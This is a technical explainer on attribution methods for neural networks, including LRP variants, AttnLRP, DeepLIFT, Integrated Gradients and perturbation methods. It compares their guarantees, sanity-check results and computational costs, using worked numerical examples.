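Most of these rules don't need special propagation code. Ali and colleagues observed that Gradient×Input gives the CP-LRP scores if the software treats the attention weights and the denominators as constants when it computes derivatives. Arras and colleagues extended this approach to AttnLRP. The table shows one way to write each operation, with "const" marking a quantity that keeps its value but has no derivative.

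| Operation | Form for the backward pass | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in CP-LRP | Σ const(p_i) · v_i | Only the values get relevance |
| Normalisation | (x − mean) / const(standard deviation) | Relevance no longer vanishes |
| Activation function | z · const(g(z)/z) | Identity rule |
| Product in AttnLRP | ½·a·b + const(½·a·b) | Each factor gets half |
| Softmax in AttnLRP | softmax(z) | Taylor rule |

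The product needs a slightly larger change than the other rows. Treating one factor as constant would assign all the relevance to the other, so the software has to halve the derivative instead. Softmax needs no change because its Taylor rule is Gradient×Input for that layer. Multiplying the final gradient by the input embedding and summing the components gives one score per token.

Achtibat and colleagues found that LRP-ε gave noisy maps for image transformers but not for language models, possibly because text consists of discrete tokens. For image transformers, they therefore use LRP-γ in the convolutional and linear layers outside attention, and the positive-only rule for softmax. The softmax rule is slower because it computes the positive contributions to each output separately. If speed matters, they recommend blocking relevance at the softmax, as CP-LRP does, because the loss in accuracy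 was small.

### One attention output under both rule sets

An invented example shows where the relevance goes. An attention layer is updating the second of two tokens, and that token's query is 1. The tokens' keys are 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and 0, and their values are 8 and 0. The matching scores are therefore 1.10 and 0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 · 8 + 0.25 · 0 = 6.

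CP-LRP gives the whole 6 to the value of the first token. AttnLRP takes these steps:

1. All 6 units belong to the product of the first weight and the first value, so each gets 3.
2. The first matching score gets 1.10 · (3 − 0.75 · 3) = 0.82. The second gets nothing because it is zero. The remaining 2.18 goes to the hidden bias of the softmax.
3. The first matching score is the product of the second token's query and the first token's key, so each gets 0.41.

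| Method | Value of token 1 | Key of token 1 | Query of token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 6 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 9.30 |
| CP-LRP | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| AttnLRP | 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The second token contributes nothing through its value, but its query directs attention to the first token. If that query were zero, both attention weights would be 1/2 and the output would fall from 6 to 4. CP-LRP does not capture this influence. AttnLRP does, but its score of 0.41 is much smaller than the drop of 2, and more than a third of the output's relevance is not assigned to either token. CP-LRP is therefore the better choice for dividing the output among the tokens, and AttnLRP for finding what influenced the attention weights.

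Neither set of rules is designed to predict the effect of removing a token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) covers cases where LRP scores differ from that effect.

### What the AttnLRP paper reported in 2024

Achtibat and colleagues claimed that AttnLRP was more faithful than all the methods they compared it with. They replaced parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area indicates a more faithful attribution. They tested the methods on ViT-B-16, an image transformer, and LLaMa 2-7b, a language model that is now several generations old.

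| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers by multiplying them, and the version in the table also weights them by their gradients.

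The image results provide little support for the new attention rules. Replacing LRP-ε with LRP-γ raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP scored only 0.13 higher. AttnLRP's advantage on LLaMa 2-7b is better evidence, because both methods used LRP-ε there.

In a second test, Achtibat and colleagues used questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text and checked whether the token with the highest score was part of the answer. For Flan-T5-XL, it was in 94% of cases with AttnLRP and 91% with CP-LRP. For Mixtral 8x7b, the figures were 96% and 50%. The difference for Mixtral is 46 percentage points, though the paper calls it a 46% improvement.

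Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small network uses softmax to select which of several subnetworks process each token. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gap to these additional softmax and gated layers. The test assumes the model relies only on the answer, which they concede isn't entirely accurate. On Mixtral, a perturbation method called AtMan matched the full extent of the answer better than AttnLRP, with an overlap of 0.83 compared with 0.72.

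AttnLRP also scores the neurons inside the model. The small language model Phi-1.5 predicted the word "Arctic" to complete a sentence about where the ice bear lives, and AttnLRP ranked a neuron that responded to text about cold among the most relevant. When Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and amplified another associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons mattered in that sentence, but a single example can't show how often the method finds relevant neurons.

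### Relevance for positions

Attention alone would treat a text as an unordered set of tokens, so transformers also encode each token's position. Some add a vector to each token's embedding, either learned or computed from sine and cosine functions. Many current language models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the position. ALiBi adjusts the matching scores according to the distance between the tokens.

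Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier rules ignored this information, and they treat every input as a pair of token and position. If the network adds a position P to an embedding E, the position gets its proportional share of the relevance of the sum z:

R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(z)

For rotary encodings, the rotation at each position gets half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key, separately in each layer. A token's final score is the sum of its positive relevance from the embedding and from the positions in all layers.

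In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer with learned positions, the positions accounted for 9% to 22% of the relevance. Leaving out this share would break conservation, but a user can avoid the loss by scoring the sum of embedding and position as a single input, as Ali and colleagues did. The argument for a separate positional share is weaker still for rotary encodings, because the rotation at a given position is a fixed linear operation and the older rules can pass all the relevance through it to the token. Separating the positional share may be informative, but conservation doesn't require it.

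Bakish and colleagues also construct a two-token example in which the output depends only on position, yet the older rules give both tokens a score of zero. The example leaves out the softmax, which would make the weights add up to 1. Since both tokens have the same value, the output would then no longer depend on position.

The experimental results are more persuasive, though uneven. Bakish and colleagues restored the tokens of film reviews in order of relevance, as Ali and colleagues had done. With LLaMA 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 0.779 and the new method 0.796. With LLaMA 3-8B, the new method raised the score from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions, but only from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next word.

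For the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, the paper claims a 51% reduction in a measure of error, but that figure is for a variant that uses positional relevance alone. The full method reduced the error by 39%, from 8.07 to 4.92.

On DeiT, removing the least relevant parts of an image first did less damage with the new method than with AttnLRP. A better method should do more damage when the most relevant parts are removed first, but the new method did less than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons. Its maps matched the outlines of objects slightly better, with an average overlap of 51.4% for the largest model, compared with 50.1% for AttnLRP.

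Part of the gain may come from how the method adds up scores. Without the step that collects only positive relevance from each layer, the LLaMa 2-7B result fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Because the method discards negative relevance, its final scores lack the conservation property that motivated the method and can't show evidence against a prediction.

The rule for ALiBi needs more work. It splits the relevance of a distance i − j between the two positions in proportion to i and −j. (The paper omits the minus sign from the second share, evidently by mistake.) For neighbouring tokens at positions 1,000 and 999, the shares are 1,000 and −999 times the original relevance. LRP-0 has the same problem when contributions nearly cancel. None of the models in the paper's experiments use ALiBi.

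### Other architectures

The same building blocks appear in other networks, so many of the rules carry over. Arras and colleagues trace the extension of LRP from convolutional networks to recurrent networks, transformers and, in 2024, selective state space models. These models process a sequence by updating a running summary instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the backward-pass form of AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series, and estimates how strongly each input influences the forecast by averaging the size of the relevance over many examples. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) works with the individual operations the software records during the forward pass, so it doesn't need separate rules for each architecture.

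Like CP-LRP, the related 2023 method ALTI-Logit holds attention weights and normalisation denominators constant. However, it doesn't trace relevance through the feed-forward blocks, the layers between the attention layers that process each token separately. Each block keeps its own score, so ALTI-Logit can show that a block mattered but not which words caused its contribution. The token and block scores add up to the logit, apart from the share of the biases. Arras and colleagues adapted ALTI-Logit to the LLaMA models. They didn't adapt it to BERT, an older language model that normalises after each block instead of before it, because that would have required a substantial redesign.

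## What the propagation rules guarantee, and where they fail

Because a propagation rule is somebody's choice, its users need a reason to trust the scores. Proven properties could supply one. Three of them matter most in the argument between gradient-based and propagation-based methods:

- Conservation: the scores add up to the output, or to its difference from the baseline output.
- Continuity: nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs get nearly identical scores.
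- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

The table compares the main methods on ReLU networks.

| Method | Conservation | Continuity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, exact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient×Input | Only without biases | No | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes, with an exception for some baselines | Yes |
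| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Yes, if the network multiplies no activations together | Yes, with the same exception | No |
| LRP-0 | Apart from biases | No | Yes |
| LRP-ε | No | Yes, but steep if ε is small | No |
| Positive-only rule | Apart from positive biases | Yes | No |

Sarpong and Commey reasonably describe choosing a method as choosing which properties to keep. But satisfying all three properties doesn't show that a method's scores are any good, though failing one can count against it. For example, a method that assigns the whole difference from the baseline output to the first feature, and zero to all the others, satisfies all three but doesn't explain the output.

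### Conservation

Propagation methods conserve relevance as long as every neuron passes on exactly what it receives. A positive bias absorbs some relevance, and a negative bias adds some. If h1 in the example network were ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5), its activation at (2, 1) would be 0.5, and LRP-0 would split this into 2 for x1, −1 for x2 and −0.5 for the bias. The inputs would receive 1 in total, twice the neuron's relevance. The positive-only rule avoids this because it leaves negative biases out of the denominator. Spreading the bias's share evenly over the neuron's inputs also restores the total, but it credits the inputs with an effect that none of them caused.

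With LRP-ε, a neuron whose sum is z passes on z/(z + ε) of its relevance, and these fractions multiply from layer to layer. If every sum is 1, about 91% of the relevance is left after ten layers when ε is 0.01, but only 39% when ε is 0.1.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires sensitivity, a weaker property than conservation. If the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The paper's test case is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a one-input version of the saturated function used to introduce DeepLIFT. As before, DeepLIFT gives the feature credit, while Gradient×Input and LRP-0 give it zero. The paper says that LRP also avoids the problem by using a baseline, but LRP-0 has no baseline. LRP-0 therefore fails sensitivity, even though it conserves relevance if the bias's share is counted.

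### Continuity

Continuity can be measured by the largest value, over all pairs of inputs, of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where R(x) is the list of scores. A method whose scores jump has no upper limit on this ratio. Gradient×Input and LRP-0 jump wherever a neuron switches on or off, while the positive-only rule changes gradually there.

Leave-one-out and Shapley values are sums and differences of outputs, and a ReLU network's output is continuous, so these scores never jump. Integrated Gradients averages over a path, which usually smooths out the jumps in the gradient, but the example network is an exception. The table gives the Integrated Gradients scores on either side of the point where h1 switches off. DeepLIFT agrees with Integrated Gradients here because the network has only one hidden layer.

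| Method | Scores at (2, 1.99) | Scores at (2, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (2.01, 0) | (2, 0.01) |
| Shapley values | (3.005, 0.995) | (3, 1.01) |
| Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, baseline (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 2.01) |
| Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, baseline (0, 2) | (2.01, −0.01) | (2, 0.01) |

With a baseline of zero, h1 is active along the entire line to (2, 1.99) and inactive along the entire line to (2, 2.01), so averaging the gradients along each line does not smooth out the difference between them. With a baseline of (0, 2), h1 is inactive for almost all of both lines. The exception therefore particularly affects networks without biases, where a single gradient also gives the exact Integrated Gradients scores.

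*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues that DeepLIFT's scores are a fixed linear function of the difference between input and baseline as long as no neuron switches on or off. This is exact only if every neuron is in the same state at the input and at the baseline. For example, when a neuron's sum is −1 at the baseline, DeepLIFT's factor for it is 1/2 at a sum of 1 and 2/3 at a sum of 2. The factor changes smoothly, so DeepLIFT's scores don't jump unless a neuron's sum at the baseline is exactly zero. The paper also objects that DeepLIFT can give two redundant features unequal scores because their weights differ. This is true of every method that gives w_i·x_i on a linear model.

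### One function, two networks

The best-known argument against DeepLIFT and LRP comes from the appendix of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It uses two small networks:

Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

They could only differ where x1 is below 1, and there both output zero, so they compute the same function. At (3, 1), the output is 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0. DeepLIFT divides this change of 1 as follows:

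- In network A, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1. The output rises by only half as much, so DeepLIFT halves every contribution. The inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the rise, and their scores are 1.5 and −0.5.
- In network B, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, and the output rises by the same amount. The neuron ReLU(x1 − 1) rises from 0 to 2, and all of this goes to x1. The scores are 2 and −1.

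Network B subtracts 1 from x1 alone, so only x1's score is reduced. Network A subtracts 1 after combining the inputs, so DeepLIFT scales down both scores.

The difficulty arises when a step combines several inputs, because a finite change can then be divided among them in more than one way. The position of the nonlinearity determines which division DeepLIFT uses. The paper's explanation is that the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, but the formula it gives can't be the reason, because the intermediate difference cancels and the two sides are equal.

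Other methods give these scores at (3, 1):

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (1.5, −0.25) | (1.6, −0.33) |
| Positive-only rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The paper's caption lists LRP among the methods that give different scores. This can't be true of LRP-0, which equals Gradient×Input in any ReLU network and therefore depends only on the function. The paper also uses network A to show a failure of deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Both give x2 a score of zero for every input, even though raising x2 lowers the output whenever the output is positive. The score is zero because the signal that reaches ReLU(x2) on the backward pass is negative, and both methods block negative signals there.

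The positive-only rule happens to pass this test, but other changes to a network can badly distort its scores. Suppose we add to the example network two identical neurons that each compute ReLU(x2), and connect them to the output with weights of 100 and −100. They cancel, so every prediction stays the same. At (2, 1), however, the positive contributions to the output become 1, 3 and 100, and the scores change from (3, 1) to about (0.12, 3.88).

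*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) does the same thing to VGG19, a full-sized image classifier. The paper disconnects parts of the image from the output, so a good method should give those parts no attribution. It then inserts a linear layer in which contributions from these parts cancel out. The network still computes the same function, but the positive-only rule moves nearly all the attribution to the disconnected parts.

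### Should the scores depend on the computation?

A defender of propagation can reply that the two networks work differently, and that a method for explaining computations should give results that depend on the computation. Similarly, if one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 in a loop and another uses a formula, explanations of how they reach 5,050 should differ.

This reply is good for someone who wants to know what happens inside a particular network, but much weaker for someone who wants to know which features a decision depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan point out that training can produce different weights for the same function, for instance because of the random starting values. A loan applicant is unlikely to accept a different explanation for that reason. A company could also mislead an auditor by adding neurons that cancel each other out, which would let it steer the heatmap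 without changing any decisions. This doesn't work against methods that depend only on the function, although a dishonest developer can exploit other weaknesses in LIME and SHAP.

The reply also can't excuse differences that come only from how the software stores a calculation. Batch normalisation is the usual example. At prediction time, it applies a fixed linear formula to the previous layer's sum z:

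output = s·(z − μ)/σ + t

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training data, and s and t are learned. If z comes from a linear layer with weights w and bias b, a single linear layer can do the work of both:

w′ = w·s/σ

b′ = (b − μ)·s/σ + t

Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and −2 to z, and batch normalisation only adds 2, so the output is 4. With separate layers, the positive-only rule splits the output's relevance equally between z and the added constant, so the first input gets 2. In the merged layer, the positive contributions are 4 from the first input and 2 from the bias, so the first input gets 4 · 4/6, or about 2.67. LRP-0 gives the inputs 4 and −2 either way.

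Neither 2 nor 2.67 is the true value, but merging the steps is still sensible because users who always do it get the same scores for the same layer, however the programmer wrote it. Merging can't make the scores for networks A and B agree, because those networks have a ReLU between the steps. A similar ambiguity arises in attention layers, where scores depend on how one factors a product.

### How the upper layers drop out

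*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) makes a more damaging criticism, that many propagation methods hardly use the last layers of a network, which distinguish between the classes. It supports this with a short mathematical argument and experiments.

In a hypothetical network with two neurons in every layer, the upper left neuron always passes 0.7 of its relevance to the lower left neuron and 0.3 to the lower right one. The upper right neuron always passes 0.4 to the lower left neuron and 0.6 to the lower right one. An explanation starts with all the relevance on the left neuron for class 1 and on the right neuron for class 2.

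| Layers passed | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.002 |

Each layer replaces the relevances with mixtures of the same two patterns, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The difference between the classes after k layers is therefore 0.3 to the power k, and both classes approach the pattern (4/7, 3/7).

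In every layer, the positive-only rule's shares form a matrix without negative entries, and running the rule through the network multiplies these matrices together. Sixt and colleagues prove that such a product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. Rescaling the heatmap removes the remaining difference in scale. Their proof requires the matrices to converge and excludes a few special cases, such as a limit with two orthogonal columns.

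Convolutions slow this convergence because each neuron is connected to only a small patch of the layer below. If the filters cover a single position, the patterns converge separately at each position. In ResNet-50, however, the last group of convolutional layers has a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, and a few 3 × 3 filters can mix them all.

Negative shares can prevent the convergence. If the two neurons pass on (2, −1) and (−1, 2), each still passes on a total of 1, but the difference between the classes triples in every layer and reaches 243 after five layers. Stability and class information are hard to combine because shares between 0 and 1 shrink every difference on the way down, including the one between the classes. Shares of mixed sign can preserve that difference but may also amplify noise.

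DeepLIFT is the only modified backward pass that didn't converge, because it lets negative weights turn positive relevance negative and negative relevance positive. When Sixt and colleagues removed these sign changes, DeepLIFT converged, as their theory predicts. LRP-0 didn't converge either, but they class it as a gradient method.

They tested the methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. For each image, they started several backward passes from random relevances and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity rose to at least 0.99 for every modified method except DeepLIFT and LRP-0. LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. Even in the six-layer network, the positive-only rule's median similarity was above 0.999999.

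The same study also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images are, was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. On one photograph, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

This is hard to notice in heatmaps of ImageNet photographs because most of them show a single object, and a map that highlights that object looks right whichever class the user asked about. It is a serious fault for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but Sixt and colleagues accept that it may do little harm in some applications, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details are predictive and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

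### Can a better mixture of rules fix it?

The usual answer is a composite like those of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, which favours positive contributions only below the last layers. Sixt and colleagues found that this helps less than it appears to. VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, and when they used LRP-0 there, altering the network's weights did change the maps. But it mostly made whole regions stronger or weaker. The relevance still converged once it reached the convolutional layers, so the upper layers could no longer affect which details stood out within a region. The composite didn't solve the problem at all in ResNet-50. That network averages over all positions just before its only fully connected layer, so every position starts with the same relevance vector.

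Other researchers subtract the map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the maps for different classes look different, but it uses only the small difference that remains after the convergence, which would be 0.002 after five layers in the two-neuron example.

A composite is therefore a reasonable choice for VGG-16 when the user wants to know which region supports a class. For a network like ResNet-50, the user should at least compare the maps for two classes before trusting either.

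### Randomising the network

Sixt and colleagues also used an older test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the explanation maps before and after. It randomises the layers one after another, starting at the output, or a single layer at a time. The maps should change, as they would for a linear model. In w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so an explanation based on it changes when the weights do. A companion test, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes, compares a normal model with one trained on shuffled labels.

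Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, did badly in the original study. Part of the published result was wrong because a bug in the code, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed, kept these maps identical when early layers were randomised. In their own runs, guided backpropagation still failed, as did the positive-only rule and most other modified backward passes, but DeepLIFT passed.

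Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that an explanation must depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on this randomisation test. Yet when the researchers blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, the patches these methods had scored highest mattered more to the prediction than those picked out by the gradient, Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients.

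Part of the explanation is that the test rewards noise. The similarity index contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise images have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor almost zero, and the test counts low similarity as success. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so they have an unfair advantage.

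Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the lake matter, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Regions with strong activations also tend to keep their influence. In Binder and colleagues' analysis of random weights, if two groups of neurons are equally large and one is ten times as active, a positive contribution from the more active group has only about a 3% chance of being matched by the other. Residual (skip) connections preserve even more of the network's behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated with the old ones, and the LRP map barely changed, as it should.

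The results also depend on how the maps display the scores and on the task. Binder and colleagues cite work in which Integrated Gradients failed the test when the maps showed only the size of the scores, but passed when they kept the sign. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed when networks were trained on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

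Binder and colleagues argue convincingly that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on the map, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. However, two of the findings against the positive-only rule still stand because they don't involve random weights. The maps for two classes of the same trained network were almost identical, and random relevances ended up in the same pattern. The blurring test also provides little support for the rule. Blurring the only object in a photograph lowers the score of the correct class, so a map can do well on that test without showing any difference between classes.

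Comparing the scores for two classes can be inconclusive on natural images, because a network may use the same parts of an image for both. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues avoid this problem in *Do Explanations Explain?* by creating separate features for each class. They place two patches on an image of random noise and adjust the pixels until one patch drives class a and the other drives class b. Removing the patch for one class must leave the other class's output unchanged. The scores should then move from one patch to the other when the user switches from explaining a to explaining b. They compare methods including Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and a SHAP variant built on DeepLIFT, but not LRP, for which the test would be especially informative.

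### Small changes that redraw the heatmap

Continuity rules out jumps, but scores can still change very quickly. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is now well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary attribution maps while hardly changing the prediction. The attacker chooses a target map and searches for a small change δ to the input that minimises

‖R(x + δ) − target‖² + λ·(f(x + δ) − f(x))²

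The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. Nothing in this search is specific to gradients, and propagation-based maps are vulnerable too. An invented network with large weights shows why:

p = ReLU(100·x1 − 100·x2 + 1)

q = ReLU(100·x2 − 100·x1 + 1)

y = p + q

Raising x1 by about 1% from (1, 1) has these effects:

| | At (1, 1) | At (1.0101, 1) |
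|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2.01 |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-0 | (0, 0) | (101, −100) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −0.99) |
| Positive-only rule | (0.99, 0.99) | (1.99, 0) |

The small change in x1 hardly affects the output, but it changes every heatmap completely. At (1, 1), p and q are equal. The change doubles p and switches q off, so x2 loses all its relevance. The positive-only rule keeps its scores between 0 and the output, but it doesn't limit how fast they can move from one feature to another.

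One defence is to replace ReLU with a smooth function when computing the explanation, for example softplus:

ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β

A small β makes the bend at zero more gradual. With β = 0.1, the Gradient×Input scores at (1.0101, 1) shrink from (101, −100) to about (5.1, −5.0). Under the positive-only rule, p receives 54% of the output's relevance at this point, instead of all of it, so the map looks similar to the one at (1, 1).

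However, the map now explains the smoothed network instead of the real one. At (1, 1), the smoothed network outputs 14.9, while the real one outputs 2. A larger β brings the two closer together but also restores the sharp bends that the attack exploits. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, has a similar effect without changing the network.

These defences protect against someone who can alter the input, but not against a developer who alters the model. The cancelling neurons described above are one way to do that. Sixt and colleagues cite another, from a study that changed Grad-CAM's explanations at will by slightly modifying a network's architecture.

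## What each family needs from the model, and what it costs

Prediction-based methods only need to query the model, so they can explain one that runs on someone else's computer. Gradient-based and propagation-based methods need access to the model's internals, but some of them can score a thousand features in two passes through the network. Many users choose a method on these practical grounds before they consider the quality of the scores.

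### Four levels of access

| What the user can obtain | Methods this permits |
|---|---|
| The text of the answer | Removal methods that compare whole answers |
| Probabilities or logits | Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values in their usual form, and gradient estimates from many queries |
| Derivatives with respect to the input | Gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad |
| The full graph, with its activations and a rule for every operation | LRP, DeepLIFT, CP-LRP, AttnLRP |

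Anyone who has a model's weights and code can get both its derivatives and its graph, so the main difference between the last two levels is the work of writing propagation rules.

Some methods need more access to the model than is typical of their family. AtMan, for example, is a perturbation method, but it can't be used through an ordinary interface because it suppresses tokens by changing the attention weights inside the model. Propagation can also be applied to models that weren't built as neural networks. Samek and Müller describe how researchers rewrite clustering and anomaly-detection models as networks and then apply LRP to them.

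Companies that offer a model only through an interface typically return text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a security reason to withhold gradients and logits, since attackers can use them to extract private data. Without them, outsiders are limited to prediction-based methods. They could run LRP on an open model that behaves similarly, but the scores would explain the open model. The company could run LRP itself and publish the scores, but outsiders would have to trust the scores.

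### Explanations from text or a few probabilities

PromptExp explains a language model's answer by masking one token of the prompt at a time and comparing the new answer with the original. It has three ways to measure the difference:

- Log-probability: the average fall in the log-probability of the original answer's tokens.
- Similarity: 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two answers, after a separate language model has turned each into a list of numbers.
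- Overlap: 1 minus the share of the new answer's tokens that also occur in the original answer.

The last two need only text. The overlap measure is flawed because it ignores anything that disappears from the answer. If the original answer is "Paris is the capital" and the new one is "Paris", the masked token scores zero.

Dong and colleagues tested the methods on a model prompted to classify sentences as positive or negative. They replaced either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring words with random ones and counted how often the model's answer changed. With a good method, the answer should change often in the first case and rarely in the second.

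| Method | Access | Llama-2, highest / lowest | GPT-3.5, highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Text | 68% / 29% | 70% / 8% |
| Overlap | Text | 53% / 38% | 55% / 5% |
| Log-probability | Probabilities | 60% / 37% | 63% / 9% |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 68% / 32% | – |

On Llama-2, scoring words by comparing the text of the answers worked about as well as Integrated Gradients, which needs far more access to the model. This is encouraging for users of closed models, although the test favours the text comparison because both measure the same kind of change in the answer.

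Text output also doesn't show much of the effect of removing a word. If masking a word lowers the probability of "POSITIVE" from 0.99 to 0.6, the model still answers "POSITIVE" and the word scores zero. Dong and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero to reduce randomness. At higher settings, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a user would have to repeat each query to separate the effect of the masked word from chance.

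Probabilities should solve the first problem, but the interface to GPT-3.5 returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If a token from the original answer was missing from this list, Dong and colleagues set its log-probability to zero, which is unfortunate because that means a probability of 1. Suppose masking a word lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001, and the token drops off the list. The true fall in log-probability is 6.8, but the method records a rise of 0.1. Using the twentieth token's probability instead would at least give a lower limit for the fall.

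This may help to explain why the log-probability measure did poorly on GPT-3.5 in another test. Dong and colleagues added "Give a short answer" to prompts and checked whether the suffix's score correlated with how much it changed the answer's length. The correlation was −0.06 for the log-probability measure, compared with 0.20 for similarity and 0.21 for overlap. The researchers attribute the poor result to the limited list of tokens, which is probably right but incomplete.

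### Counting passes

The table gives the number of passes needed to explain one output with n input features. The last column gives this number for a 1,000-token prompt, counting a backward pass as equal to a forward pass.

| Method | Passes | Cost for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 forward | 1,001 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | 1 forward per sample | The chosen number of samples |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-0, LRP-ε | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
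| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100 |

A forward pass and a backward pass take about the same amount of computation. In a linear layer, the forward pass multiplies the activations by the weights, and the backward pass multiplies the incoming signal by the transpose of those weights. Training needs another multiplication to compute the derivatives with respect to the weights, but attribution can skip it.

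DeepLIFT's extra forward pass is for the baseline, so users who explain many inputs against the same baseline need to run it only once.

The user chooses the number of samples for LIME and KernelSHAP, but a regression with 1,000 coefficients and no complexity penalty needs at least about 1,000 samples to have a unique solution, and more to keep the random error small. Achtibat and colleagues left KernelSHAP out of their tests on large language models because it required too much computation. In 2019, Samek and Müller reported that LIME needed several minutes to explain a single prediction of GoogLeNet, an image classifier that is tiny by current standards.

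Counting passes understates the computation LRP-γ requires. For LRP-0, the denominators are the sums z that the forward pass has already computed. LRP-γ changes the weights to w + γ·w⁺, so each linear layer needs another forward multiplication to compute the new denominators, making three multiplications per layer instead of two.

Propagation takes more computation in transformers because their activations can be negative, so a positive contribution can come from two positive factors or two negative ones. The positive-only rule handles these cases separately. Including the ordinary forward pass, this takes five multiplications per layer.

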